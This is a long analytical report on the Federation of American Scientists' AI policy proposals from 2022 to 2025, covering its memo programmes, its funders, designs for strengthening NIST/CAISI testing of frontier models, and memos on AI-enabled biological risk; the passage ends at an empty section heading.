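# The Federation of American Scientists' AI policy work, 2022 to 2025

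## What FAS is and how it produces AI policy proposals

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit science policy organisation in Washington. Scientists, many of them from the wartime atomic bomb project, founded it in 1945, and it still publishes widely used counts of the world's nuclear warheads. It now also works on climate, health, education, the federal workforce and emerging technology. Much of its recent growth came under its chief executive, Daniel Correa, whose first full year in the post was 2022. He wrote in FAS's *Annual Report 2022* that the staff had doubled in a year.

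Between 2022 and 2025 FAS published dozens of proposals on artificial intelligence, many of them through its Day One Project. The project grew out of a 2019 plan to collect 100 science and technology proposals that the winner of the 2020 presidential election could use from the first day in office, and it then became permanent. *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas* (Correa, 2024) counts 18 "accelerators" (group courses in writing and promoting a proposal) since the first batch of proposals, with 183 participants and 132 further memos and recommendations. FAS calls this approach policy entrepreneurship. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) defines it as giving experts the tools, guidance and contacts to shape a policy and then work directly with policymakers on it.

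AI was a small part of this at first. In January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) proposed a federal facility for checking whether the AI models that agencies buy for public services are secure and robust. It was one of ten memos from a seven-week accelerator that also covered healthcare and economic competitiveness. FAS's annual report for 2022 has no section on AI. *FAS Annual Report 2023* describes an AI team that had supported work on six bills and received requests for help or briefings from more than 40 congressional offices.

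### The federal setting

Many of the AI proposals concern one agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST mostly writes standards, guidance and test methods that companies adopt by choice. Its role in AI changed several times while FAS's authors were writing:

- **January 2023:** NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and managing the risks of AI systems. Slides by NIST (2024) mention a roadmap of future work that came out with it.
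- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 AI executive order). The White House summary, which the biosecurity newsletter Pandora Report (2023) quoted, promised new standards for safety and security along with measures on privacy, civil rights, workers and competition. Part of the technical work fell to NIST, which released four publications in support of the order on a single day in July 2024, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
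- **November 2023:** The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST for testing advanced AI models.
- **January 2025:** President Trump's administration revoked Biden's order on its first day in office, as Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* recounts.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The word "safety" went.
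- **July 2025:** The White House published its AI Action Plan. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), cites the plan as an example of the administration's deregulatory, "innovation first" approach.

Policy changed again on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. The centre looks fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that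 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. It may also have been renamed again, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it CAISSI.

### From a call for ideas to a memo

People usually submit ideas to FAS through a year-round open call, described on its *Day One Project* page in early 2025. An applicant describes an idea in 350 words or less and adds a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. Staff review submissions every two weeks and pick the ones they find most compelling. The author then spends perhaps 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months exchanging drafts and comments with FAS's experts. FAS also introduces the author to "idea customers", people who could help carry out the proposal. Officially, a memo runs to two or three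 pages and under 1,000 words, but recent memos on the same page had reading times of 6 to 12 minutes, so the limit was evidently loose.

When FAS wants proposals on one subject, it runs a policy sprint, which combines a call for submissions, a deadline and coaching for the authors. The 2024 sprint on AI legislation is a useful example because FAS published both its terms and its results.

In *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, FAS started from the point that Congress had passed none of the many AI bills and frameworks before it. Staff wanted proposals that were "bipartisan and pragmatic" and addressed AI's risks as well as its benefits. They invited schoolteachers, labour organisers and journalists to apply, as well as academics and lawyers. Applications closed on 29 March, and FAS planned to announce its choices by 10 April, with work to start in mid-April.

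Each author could expect to spend three or four hours a week on the work and attend up to four sessions. In return, FAS offered a mentor from its staff, technical editing and $1,500 per accepted proposal. Proposals were to be 1,000 to 3,000 words long and addressed to Congress, whereas past memos had been aimed at federal agencies. FAS hoped authors would then pitch their ideas by video to policymakers and congressional staff. It promised to help advance the proposals but warned that it could not guarantee that anyone would take them up.

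FAS published 15 memos between 24 and 28 June, according to the dates in its *Day One 2025* (2024). *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) sorts them by theme: six on education, four on research and innovation, three on trust, safety and privacy, and two on healthcare. Only a few, such as the proposals for an early warning system and for legal protection of independent safety researchers, were mainly about risks from advanced AI. The mix of topics depends on who applies as well as on what FAS is looking for, so the proportions are not a reliable guide to how FAS ranks the problems.

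The previous year's sprint on AI and biology was smaller and more narrowly focused. FAS wanted material for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advised Congress and was about to write an interim report. According to FAS's *Bio x AI Policy Development Sprint* (2023), staff would choose ideas that were specific, actionable at the federal level and open to bipartisan support. Participants would meet as a group three to five times to refine their ideas and draft new ones, then write a page to a page and a half each. FAS estimated that the work would take 15 to 20 hours over two months. It also promised not to publish details of tools or vulnerabilities that could help someone misuse them. A post titled *Bio x AI policy call for ideas* publicized the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where catastrophic risk is a regular subject.

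Sprints mostly end with a written proposal, and FAS's Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship is meant to fund the work that follows. FAS piloted it in 2022 with four early-career researchers, and devoted the round of 13 January to 30 June 2025 entirely to AI safety, in partnership with the Aspen Institute, a larger Washington nonprofit. FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* sets out the terms: about five hours a week, a $5,000 stipend with a possible further $1,000, compulsory training from the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, and at least three "deliverables" that would bring the fellow's idea closer to reality. Fellows also had to write up the difficulties they met and the contacts they made, including officials. FAS gave preference to people who had already written a Day One memo or taken part in something like the legislation sprint, so the programmes were meant to build on one another.

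Six fellows wrote six memos, which FAS published on 10 and 11 June 2025. The timing was awkward because applications had closed on 22 November 2024, just after the presidential election, and the fellowship began one week before the new administration revoked Biden's order. FAS has kept the format anyway, and says it chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants.

FAS also repeated its original exercise for whoever won the 2024 election. Its *Day One 2025* list includes nine memos with "AI" in the title dated between mid-December 2024 and mid-February 2025, on subjects from antitrust enforcement to government purchasing.

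### Whose views the memos express

FAS also takes positions in its own name, as when it declared its support for the biotechnology commission's final report. It does the same in letters to Congress and comments to agencies. Its website lists policy statements, public comments and press releases separately from policy memos.

A Day One memo, by contrast, doesn't necessarily state FAS's own position. FAS's *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor* (2021), an early example, carries a notice that its views are those of the authors and "do not reflect the views and opinions of the Day One Project". Publication shows that staff found an idea specific and practical enough to be worth coaching, but not that FAS prefers it to the alternatives. The library can hold several designs for the same job. For example, the 2024 sprint produced a proposal for a private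 foundation to support NIST's AI work, and the 2025 fellowship produced one for a new national centre for AI reliability and security. The two memos don't show which FAS would choose.

Some of the outside authors worked for other AI policy groups, so their memos may reflect their employer's programme more than FAS's. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that ran the accelerator with FAS, also published the same proposal as Huang's testbed memo on its own site, under the title *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*. FAS's own staff wrote some of the other memos, which are somewhat better evidence of what people inside the organisation think, though still not a formal position.

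FAS has itself blurred the line between its own recommendations and those of outside experts. In December 2023 it announced the results of the biology sprint in a press release, *The Biorevolution is Underway* (2023), under a heading that read FAS "Makes Five Policy Recommendations", although outside experts had presented them. Dutta (2024), in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, announced his own contribution largely in FAS's promotional wording. A memo is therefore fair evidence that FAS thought a subject worth attention and was willing to help an author reach officials, but any stronger claim about FAS's position needs support from a statement in FAS's name.

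### Who paid

The clearest case is a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. FAS's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced 18 months of work on AI in relation to nuclear weapons, biology, military autonomy and cyber security. The funder's record, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025), gives the same sum and purpose. The plan included "policy sprints and fellows", so the grant may have helped pay for the 2025 fellowship, but neither the fellowship's published terms nor the call for the legislation sprint names a funder.

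Other funding can be matched more easily to a subject than to a particular memo. The Carnegie Corporation's *Federation of American Scientists* grant page describes a project on nuclear command and control systems and AI's role in them. The Ford Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* entry records $300,000 of core support for the Day One Project from 2020 to 2022. The Kapor Foundation collaborated with FAS on a later call for memos on fair and trustworthy AI, part of a two-year initiative. FAS's *Policy Sprint* page describes the initiative but does not state who paid for it.

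Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, contributed to an FAS fund that places experts in federal agencies. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the arrangement in an oversight letter to the White House science office. In its *Statement on Science Funding*, Schmidt Futures answered that it was one of 20 contributors and had no control over specific appointments. Although the dispute was about government placements rather than policy memos, it bears on how independent FAS can be of its donors.

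FAS raised $35 million in the 2022 financial year and $51 million in new commitments from 31 funders in 2023. It reported that funders had restricted 99.83 per cent of the 2022 money and 99.6 per cent of the 2023 commitments to specific projects. With so little unrestricted money, FAS probably could not have expanded into AI unless funders wanted it to, but this is an inference from the totals because neither annual report gives a figure for AI alone.

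### FAS's claims about its own impact

On its Day One Project page in early 2025, FAS claimed that the project's community had "inspired over $2.6 billion in federal investment", along with eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. The figure covers every subject, and the page gave no breakdown. ARPA-H, a health research agency that had received more than $2.5 billion, could account for nearly all of it, since Correa credits a Day One memo with making the case for the agency. But FAS has also claimed a part in the $500 million that Congress provided for regional technology hubs, and the two together come to about $3 billion, so it is hard to say what the total includes. The version of the page online in November 2026, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, no longer includes the figure.

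Checking such a claim would require the list of items behind it and a comparison of each memo with the law or programme it supposedly inspired. Even a close match would not show that the memo caused the policy. Huang published the testbed memo in January 2022. That August, the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on semiconductors and research, authorised NIST to establish AI testbeds, and FAS wrote that the provision "reflects recommendations" in her memo. The dates fit, but showing that the memo made a difference would require earlier drafts of the bill, to see whether the testbed language was already there, and accounts from the congressional staff who wrote it. It would also be necessary to know what NIST then built, because an authorisation only permits an agency to act, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

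## Proposals to strengthen federal testing of AI

Huang wanted a testbed for AI that agencies were about to buy. In a July 2023 comment submitted in its own name, FAS went further and asked for a risk assessment of every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) before its release, whether or not the government would use it. The comment went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting public views for a national AI strategy.

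FAS's *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy* summarises the comment. NIST would develop the benchmarks and risk measures, building on its AI Risk Management Framework, and would need more money to do so. The measures would have to cover open-source models, academic research and fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular use), as well as major commercial models like GPT-4. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, would then enforce the assessments under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

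The enforcement step looks like the weakest part of the plan. Section 5 lets the FTC pursue a company over its conduct or claims, but requiring companies to complete an assessment before launch is closer to licensing. In its summary, FAS justifies the step only on the grounds that reducing AI risks fits the FTC's existing role. A developer could well have challenged such a rule in court, so the plan probably needed a new law.

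FAS's proposals were stronger where they relied on the government's power as a customer. NIST's framework was voluntary, and FAS wanted to make it compulsory for AI projects with federal funding. Agencies would require contractors to document and verify how they managed risk, using NIST's framework wherever an agency had no guidelines of its own. Applicants for AI grants from the National Science Foundation would also have to document their compliance. FAS also wanted to extend FedRAMP, the programme that sets security standards for the cloud services agencies use, to cover AI services. These measures would not have applied to developers that took no federal money.

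### The campaign for NIST's budget

NIST needed staff and money to write the tests. On 23 April 2024, FAS and four other organisations sent congressional appropriators a letter requesting $48 million to fully fund NIST's AI work for the 2025 financial year, including the new AI Safety Institute. According to FAS's *Federation of American Scientists Among Leading Technology Organizations Pushing Congress* (2024), more than 80 organisations signed. The signatories included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI and human extinction. The letter asked for research, standards and test methods rather than binding rules for companies, which probably helps explain why such different groups supported it.

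Congress does not seem to have provided the money. It never passed a regular spending bill for 2025 and instead extended roughly the previous year's levels. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's funding in mid-2025 at $10 million a year. The $48 million was for NIST's AI work in general, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the institute remained very small.

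In 2024 and 2025, FAS published three designs for a stronger testing body. They differ mainly in where the money comes from and who employs the experts.

### A NIST Foundation

The first proposal came out of the 2024 legislation sprint. FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* says that NIST had received less funding than it requested since the 2022 fiscal year, could not match private pay for technical staff, and worked under procurement rules that slowed new projects. More money from Congress would fix only the funding shortfall.

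Congress would therefore charter an independent charity, with its own board, to raise money from companies, philanthropies and individuals and spend it on work that supports NIST. The model is the CDC Foundation, which supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Congress authorised it in 1992, and since 1995 it has raised $2.2 billion for 1,400 health programmes. The arrangement depends on laws that let the health secretary accept unconditional gifts for the public health service and let the CDC's director accept money and voluntary services from the foundation.

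The memo's suggested uses of a foundation in AI draw on a June 2024 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP). They include rapid evaluations of new AI systems, prize competitions for building better benchmarks, and technical fellowships. The fellowships are the clearest example of how a foundation could get around federal rules. The foundation would pay an expert something closer to an industry salary, and NIST would then bring the expert in under an existing law that allows temporary staff exchanges between government and nonprofits or universities.

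The FAS memo does not estimate how much money a foundation would raise, though it notes that large donors had already given roughly $1.5 billion to AI work. IFP calculated that existing agency foundations raise an average of $67 for every federal dollar they receive. That average covers a handful of very different foundations, some of them in medicine, where donors have long experience of giving, so it is a poor forecast of what a measurement agency's foundation would raise. IFP also warned that a foundation should not replace appropriations.

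The main objection to a NIST foundation is that donors may try to buy influence. The FAS memo cites two cases from a 2019 Congressional Research Service report. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence which researchers would carry out a brain injury study it was funding through the National Institutes of Health's foundation. Coca-Cola gave money to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. A NIST foundation could face a similar conflict of interest, because its obvious corporate donors are companies whose AI models NIST would be testing.

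The memo's safeguards are fairly strict. Donors would have no say in managing projects and could not tie a gift to a specific project focus. They would have to disclose any interest in the projects they wanted to fund, and the foundation could not list them as anonymous in its accounts. An advisory board would include academics and advocacy groups as well as industry. But most large donors want to choose what they pay for, as FAS's own funders do, so a foundation that refused to let them might avoid donor influence but raise little money.

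Disclosure rules also wouldn't prevent NIST from treating a company leniently in the hope of another gift. It would probably be safest to keep corporate money out of evaluations and use it for fellowships or prizes, but the memo doesn't make that distinction.

The EPIC Act, a bill to create a NIST foundation, had already passed the House Science Committee, according to IFP's report, which the FAS memo cites. FAS's author was therefore joining an existing campaign. The bill did not become law in that Congress. Its supporters have since reintroduced it, and IFP described its passage as uncertain in a 2026 report on CAISI's funding.

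### CAISI+

A memo by one of the 2025 AI safety fellows proposes a much larger version of CAISI, called CAISI+, which would stay in the Commerce Department. Its work would include testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. It would also fund and carry out research on making AI reliable and controllable.

The third, emergency warning, is the most unusual. The director would by law become the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks, and could submit assessments to the President's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of senior national security officials, and issue formal threat warnings like those for terrorism. NIST has never had powers like these. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, partly because it does not regulate them, and some might share less with a body that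 could take their test results straight to the President.

The memo also calls for a secure computing site. Some tests need full access to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so CAISI+ would have to hold a copy of the model on its own machines. A foreign government might try to steal that copy. The memo cites an estimate that the site would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. But the site would have to meet Security Level 5, the highest in a scheme by the research organisation RAND, which means withstanding attacks by the most capable states. The core facility would have no connection to outside networks, and CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

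Setting this up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, about 7 to 16 times CAISI's $10 million. For comparison, the memo puts the initial funding of CAISI's British counterpart at about $125 million. The body would hire a technical staff of 80 to 150 using special hiring powers and the higher federal pay scales. Congress would authorise it for five years at first, and the Government Accountability Office would review it after three.

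The memo more or less concedes that the secure site is the weak point. It cites a warning from the consulting firm Gladstone AI that neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough to prevent theft by states, so the builders would first have to do new security research. If the site came late or proved infeasible, CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights, and its tests would be much shallower. The timetable adds to the problem, because the memo aims for full capacity by early 2027 but has construction starting 12 to 18 months in, or the second half of 2026 if counted from June 2025.

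### A National AI Laboratory

The third design appeared later in 2025, after the release of the AI Action Plan, in FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. By the paper's count, nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations involve the Commerce Department. It proposes that the department sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which an outside organisation runs for an agency under a long-term agreement. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages.

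The main argument for an FFRDC is that civil service pay rules don't apply to it. The memo reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on ordinary federal pay, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some also hold shares in private companies, which makes them even harder for the government to hire.

The smaller version of the laboratory, a prototype with dozens of staff, would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo gives no budget for the full version but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million a year. That is about $186,000 per employee, including computers and buildings, which is less than the top salary on the ordinary federal scale, about $195,000. A laboratory with this budget could pay a few people very well but could not match industry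 salaries for all its staff. Researchers would also be free to publish and to choose scientifically important problems, which may attract them more than the pay. The memo notes that many top industry researchers have been seeking university posts, at much lower salaries, to get more of that freedom.

To set up a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), the Commerce Department would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing source meets the need, and choose an operator. Its only current FFRDC, on cybersecurity, took about 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. The memo's general estimate is 18 months from announcement, and frontier models change a great deal in that time. The memo also lists problems at existing centres, including micromanagement by the Energy Department, drifting missions, and contracts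 renewed without properly considering alternatives.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Money | Hiring | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Foundation | Private gifts, of unknown size | Temporary fellows on outside pay | The Energy Department's new foundation took about 21 months from law to first board | Donors could include companies under test |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year from Congress, plus set-up | Special hiring powers, but still federal pay | Existing staff can start at once; the secure site takes far longer | No need for company money, but close to the White House |
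| National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions a year, or perhaps $130 million at full size | No civil service pay rules | About 18 months | An outside operator, but Commerce sets priorities and must renew the agreement at least every five years |

The laboratory memo treats CAISI, the foundation and the laboratory as parts of one system. An expanded CAISI would coordinate standards inside government and oversee the laboratory; the foundation would supply flexible money and outside partners; and the laboratory would do the large-scale technical work. This arrangement is partly meant to satisfy federal rules, which allow an agency to sponsor an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the work. The memo names CAISI as the source of that expertise.

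This makes sense in theory, but two of the three bodies would seek funding from the same appropriators, and both would evaluate frontier models. If Congress will fund only one, CAISI has the stronger case because the laboratory depends on CAISI, which can test models without a laboratory.

All three designs are for the Commerce Department. Another fellowship memo from June 2025 proposed continuous benchmarking of AI in the Defense Department, which means repeating standard tests throughout a system's life. Repeated tests are needed because a result from before purchase can no longer hold once the supplier updates the model or soldiers use it in new conditions.

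### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

CAISI's responsibilities have grown much faster than its budget. The AI Action Plan, which is not legally binding, recommends that CAISI bring AI experts into government, develop evaluations, monitor American and foreign models, and share what it learns. In 2026, IFP estimated that this work would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. It put CAISI's actual budget at about $15 million, consisting of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP's estimate, built up from staffing and other costs, falls within the CAISI+ range, so the memo's running costs look reasonable. But IFP included only a modest sum for computing, so its estimate does not support the projected cost of a Security Level 5 site.

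President Trump's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI. Congress has not decided on this funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

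A separate bill would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved it in June 2026 at $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, within the CAISI+ range, but withdrew it until the right figure was clearer. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. This effort predates FAS's memo, which mentions that members of both chambers had already introduced bills to authorise CAISI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

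The proposed laboratory does not seem to have advanced beyond the memo. IFP's list of ways to pay for CAISI's work includes a NIST foundation but no new FFRDC. NIST has continued some outside collaboration through the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which began with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026, it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

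CAISI's leadership has been less steady. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

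The CAISI+ paper proposed a direct line to the President, established in law by Congress, with yearly reports to Congress and outside reviews. The present arrangement is informal, and the centre's silence about its results has already drawn questions from Congress. In an Associated Press story, critics worried that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh, an AI programme manager at FAS, said in the same story that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

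FAS's oldest idea, a compulsory check before release, is back before Congress in a different form. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three frontier AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, where FAS had looked to the FTC, and each would let the government block dangerous models:

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte led the original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as requiring audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. He has not formally joined the revised bill.
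- **The MONITOR Act** would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

None of these accounts credits FAS with the bills. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to independent organisations. In September 2026, FAS published a memo proposing a clearinghouse to accredit such auditors and help assign them to audits. SAFE would have the government do the testing, which would require staff and secure computers similar to those proposed for CAISI+. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, about as long as the CAISI+ proposal allowed for building up the centre.

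## AI and biological risk

Most of FAS's proposals on federal testing concerned general-purpose AI models. In December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed the AI executive order, FAS published the results of its sprint on the narrower question of how AI might help someone create a dangerous biological agent and what the government could do about it.

The introduction to *Bio x AI*, FAS's collection of memos, points to a gap in oversight. AI companies had started testing large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for biological risk, but biological design tools had received much less attention. These tools are AI models trained on biological data, and scientists use them to design proteins and other biological agents. In one memo, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose found no public evidence that anyone had tested a design tool for dangerous capabilities, and no standards for doing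 so.

The dangerous capabilities are hard to remove because they are often useful too. A tool that helps researchers improve a vaccine might also help someone evade it. But a digital design can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material, usually by ordering synthetic DNA or using a laboratory. The government can therefore act on both the tools and the companies that turn designs into material.

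The collection has six memos, although FAS counted five in its press release. Three deal with design tools and two with turning designs into physical material. The remaining memo, by Jennifer Clarke, proposes an office in the Department of Agriculture to coordinate and oversee AI in farming.

### Overseeing the design tools

Moulange and Rose, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the US government to do the testing. Biden's order had given agencies 270 days to develop ways to evaluate AI models for biological and other weapons risks, and they thought this would be extremely hard for design tools. They proposed a joint programme at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, costing $2 million to set up and $2 million a year until 2030. The Energy Department would also get $10 million a year for a test site where staff could try evaluations on many tools.

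The plan would have cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's budget in mid-2025. Its rationale was that government testing would keep sensitive results secure, which is harder to guarantee with outside evaluators, and would let regulators concentrate on the riskiest tools. The plan compared this to testing drugs before sale, but it didn't require developers to submit their tools or specify what would happen if a tool failed.

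Oliver Crook, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, preferred self-governance. Developers would fill in a checklist at each stage of research, development and deployment, covering a model's size, training data, intended use, safeguards and known potential for misuse. A small committee at their institution would review the checklist and recommend changes. To limit the workload, committees would review only models covered by Biden's order or by existing rules on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse.

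Crook asked for $5 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The money would pay for a director and staff ($1.5 million), outreach to institutions ($1 million), grants for outside audits and research ($1.5 million) and yearly re-evaluation ($1 million). Institutions would do most of the work, so the plan would be cheap for the government but not necessarily for universities.

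Samuel Curtis, of the nonprofit The Future Society, focused on access to the tools. He proposed that the government pay for a computing cloud where developers could host them, but he did not estimate the cost. Scientists anywhere could use the tools there, while the cloud's operators watched for signs of misuse and cut off access where necessary. Curtis wanted to build on the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power. Its planners had mainly American users in mind, whereas one popular set of design tools comes from a consortium of more than 100 lead researchers on five continents.

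### Checks before a design becomes material

The main safeguard at this stage is synthesis screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check who is ordering it and whether the sequence is dangerous. Shrestha Rath, a biosecurity researcher, warned that better design tools would make dangerous sequences harder to detect, because screening relies heavily on comparing orders with known sequences.

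Rath therefore wanted the Energy Department and NIST to bring together developers of design tools and developers of screening software. She proposed that the government pay for new AI-based screening, since companies had little commercial reason to develop it, and for independent evaluations of how each design tool affects screening. She compared the evaluations to the crash tests that car insurers run. She also suggested that a design tool could issue a signed certificate showing how it had produced a sequence, which would give the DNA company more context for an order.

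Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity expert, proposed similar checks for automated laboratories, where customers can run experiments remotely or an AI system can run them with little supervision. Operators would verify their customers' identities and review the riskier experiments. If an AI system ordered a worrying DNA sequence, a person would have to approve the order.

Alexanian wanted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write voluntary guidance first, let laboratories try it, and perhaps make it a condition of federal funding later. DNA screening had followed the same path. This approach seems a sensible way to regulate a young industry, especially since some large operators already did some screening, but a voluntary system does little about operators who ignore it.

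### Where the proposals conflict

Crook's checklist depends on the tests that Moulange and Rose said did not exist. Without those tests, a developer asked about dangerous capabilities could often only guess, and a committee of colleagues would have little basis for disagreeing. Checklists, in turn, could help government testers choose which of the many tools to examine first. The plans would work best together, but if there is money for only one, testing looks more valuable.

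Crook also differed from Moulange and Rose on secrecy. He wanted institutions to publish their committees' proceedings and, once a project finished, the checklists, with an exception only for sensitive intellectual property. Moulange and Rose wanted to protect the results of dangerous-capability tests. Publication lets outsiders catch lax committees, but details of how a model could be misused could also help someone misuse it, so Crook's plan needed a security exception too.

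Curtis tried to reconcile openness with control, and his cloud would probably have suited scientists who lacked computing power. But it could monitor only the people who used it. Anyone with bad intentions would prefer a tool they could download and run privately, so the cloud would reduce risk only if developers stopped releasing the most dangerous tools openly. Curtis recognised that developers might resist, because they can lose users, funding and even career prospects by restricting a tool.

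Rath and Curtis disagreed about how many developers there were to persuade. Rath wrote that a few well-resourced laboratories and companies did most of the development, and that this gave the government a brief chance to set rules. Curtis described a decentralised, global community. Both could be right if a few groups build the most advanced tools and many others adapt them, but Rath's version makes regulation look much easier.

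FAS acknowledged in the collection's introduction that experts, including sprint participants, disagreed about how much risk the tools posed. In a background paper for a later FAS report, Oliver Stephenson of FAS noted that early 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI had found at most a small increase in risk from language models. By May 2025, however, the AI company Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of the model's growing knowledge of biological and other weapons.

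The disagreement matters less for screening than for controls on design tools. Screening can stop a dangerous order from someone who has never used AI, so it is worth having even if the sceptics are right. Restrictions on design tools can slow useful research, so they are much harder to justify if the tools add little to what a malicious user could already do.

### The joint response to the biotechnology commission

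In April 2024, FAS took a firmer position in its own name by joining the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a nonprofit that also works on biological threats) and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University in a response to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The commission had published policy options on AI and biology that January.

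Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, supported many of the options but wanted the commission to prioritize pandemics. They singled out AI that could make it easier to bring back extinct viruses with pandemic potential, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. Focusing on these risks would leave most work in AI and biology unaffected.

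The four organisations also asked for safeguards to come earlier. The commission had suggested standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms. The organisations replied that publication is the last step in research, after collaborators have already shared the dangerous information, and that the government should review such work before it begins. They supported a national network of automated laboratories, but only if security requirements were in place by the time it opened.

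Beyond the commission's options, the organisations recommended requiring developers to test models with significant dual-use risks. A federal agency would audit the models and tell Congress what further powers it needed. All DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines would have to screen customers and orders, and all buyers, with or without federal funding, would have to use suppliers that did so. They also asked the commission to consider limiting access to the riskiest design tools. They wanted more training in AI and biology and more green cards for foreign scientists with doctorates in critical fields.

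These demands went well beyond the sprint's memos on design tools, which relied on testing programmes, institutional review and voluntary use of a shared cloud. The response acknowledged that it was unclear whether any agency had the legal authority to audit a company's model, or to act against one it found dangerous.

### The project with the Future of Life Institute

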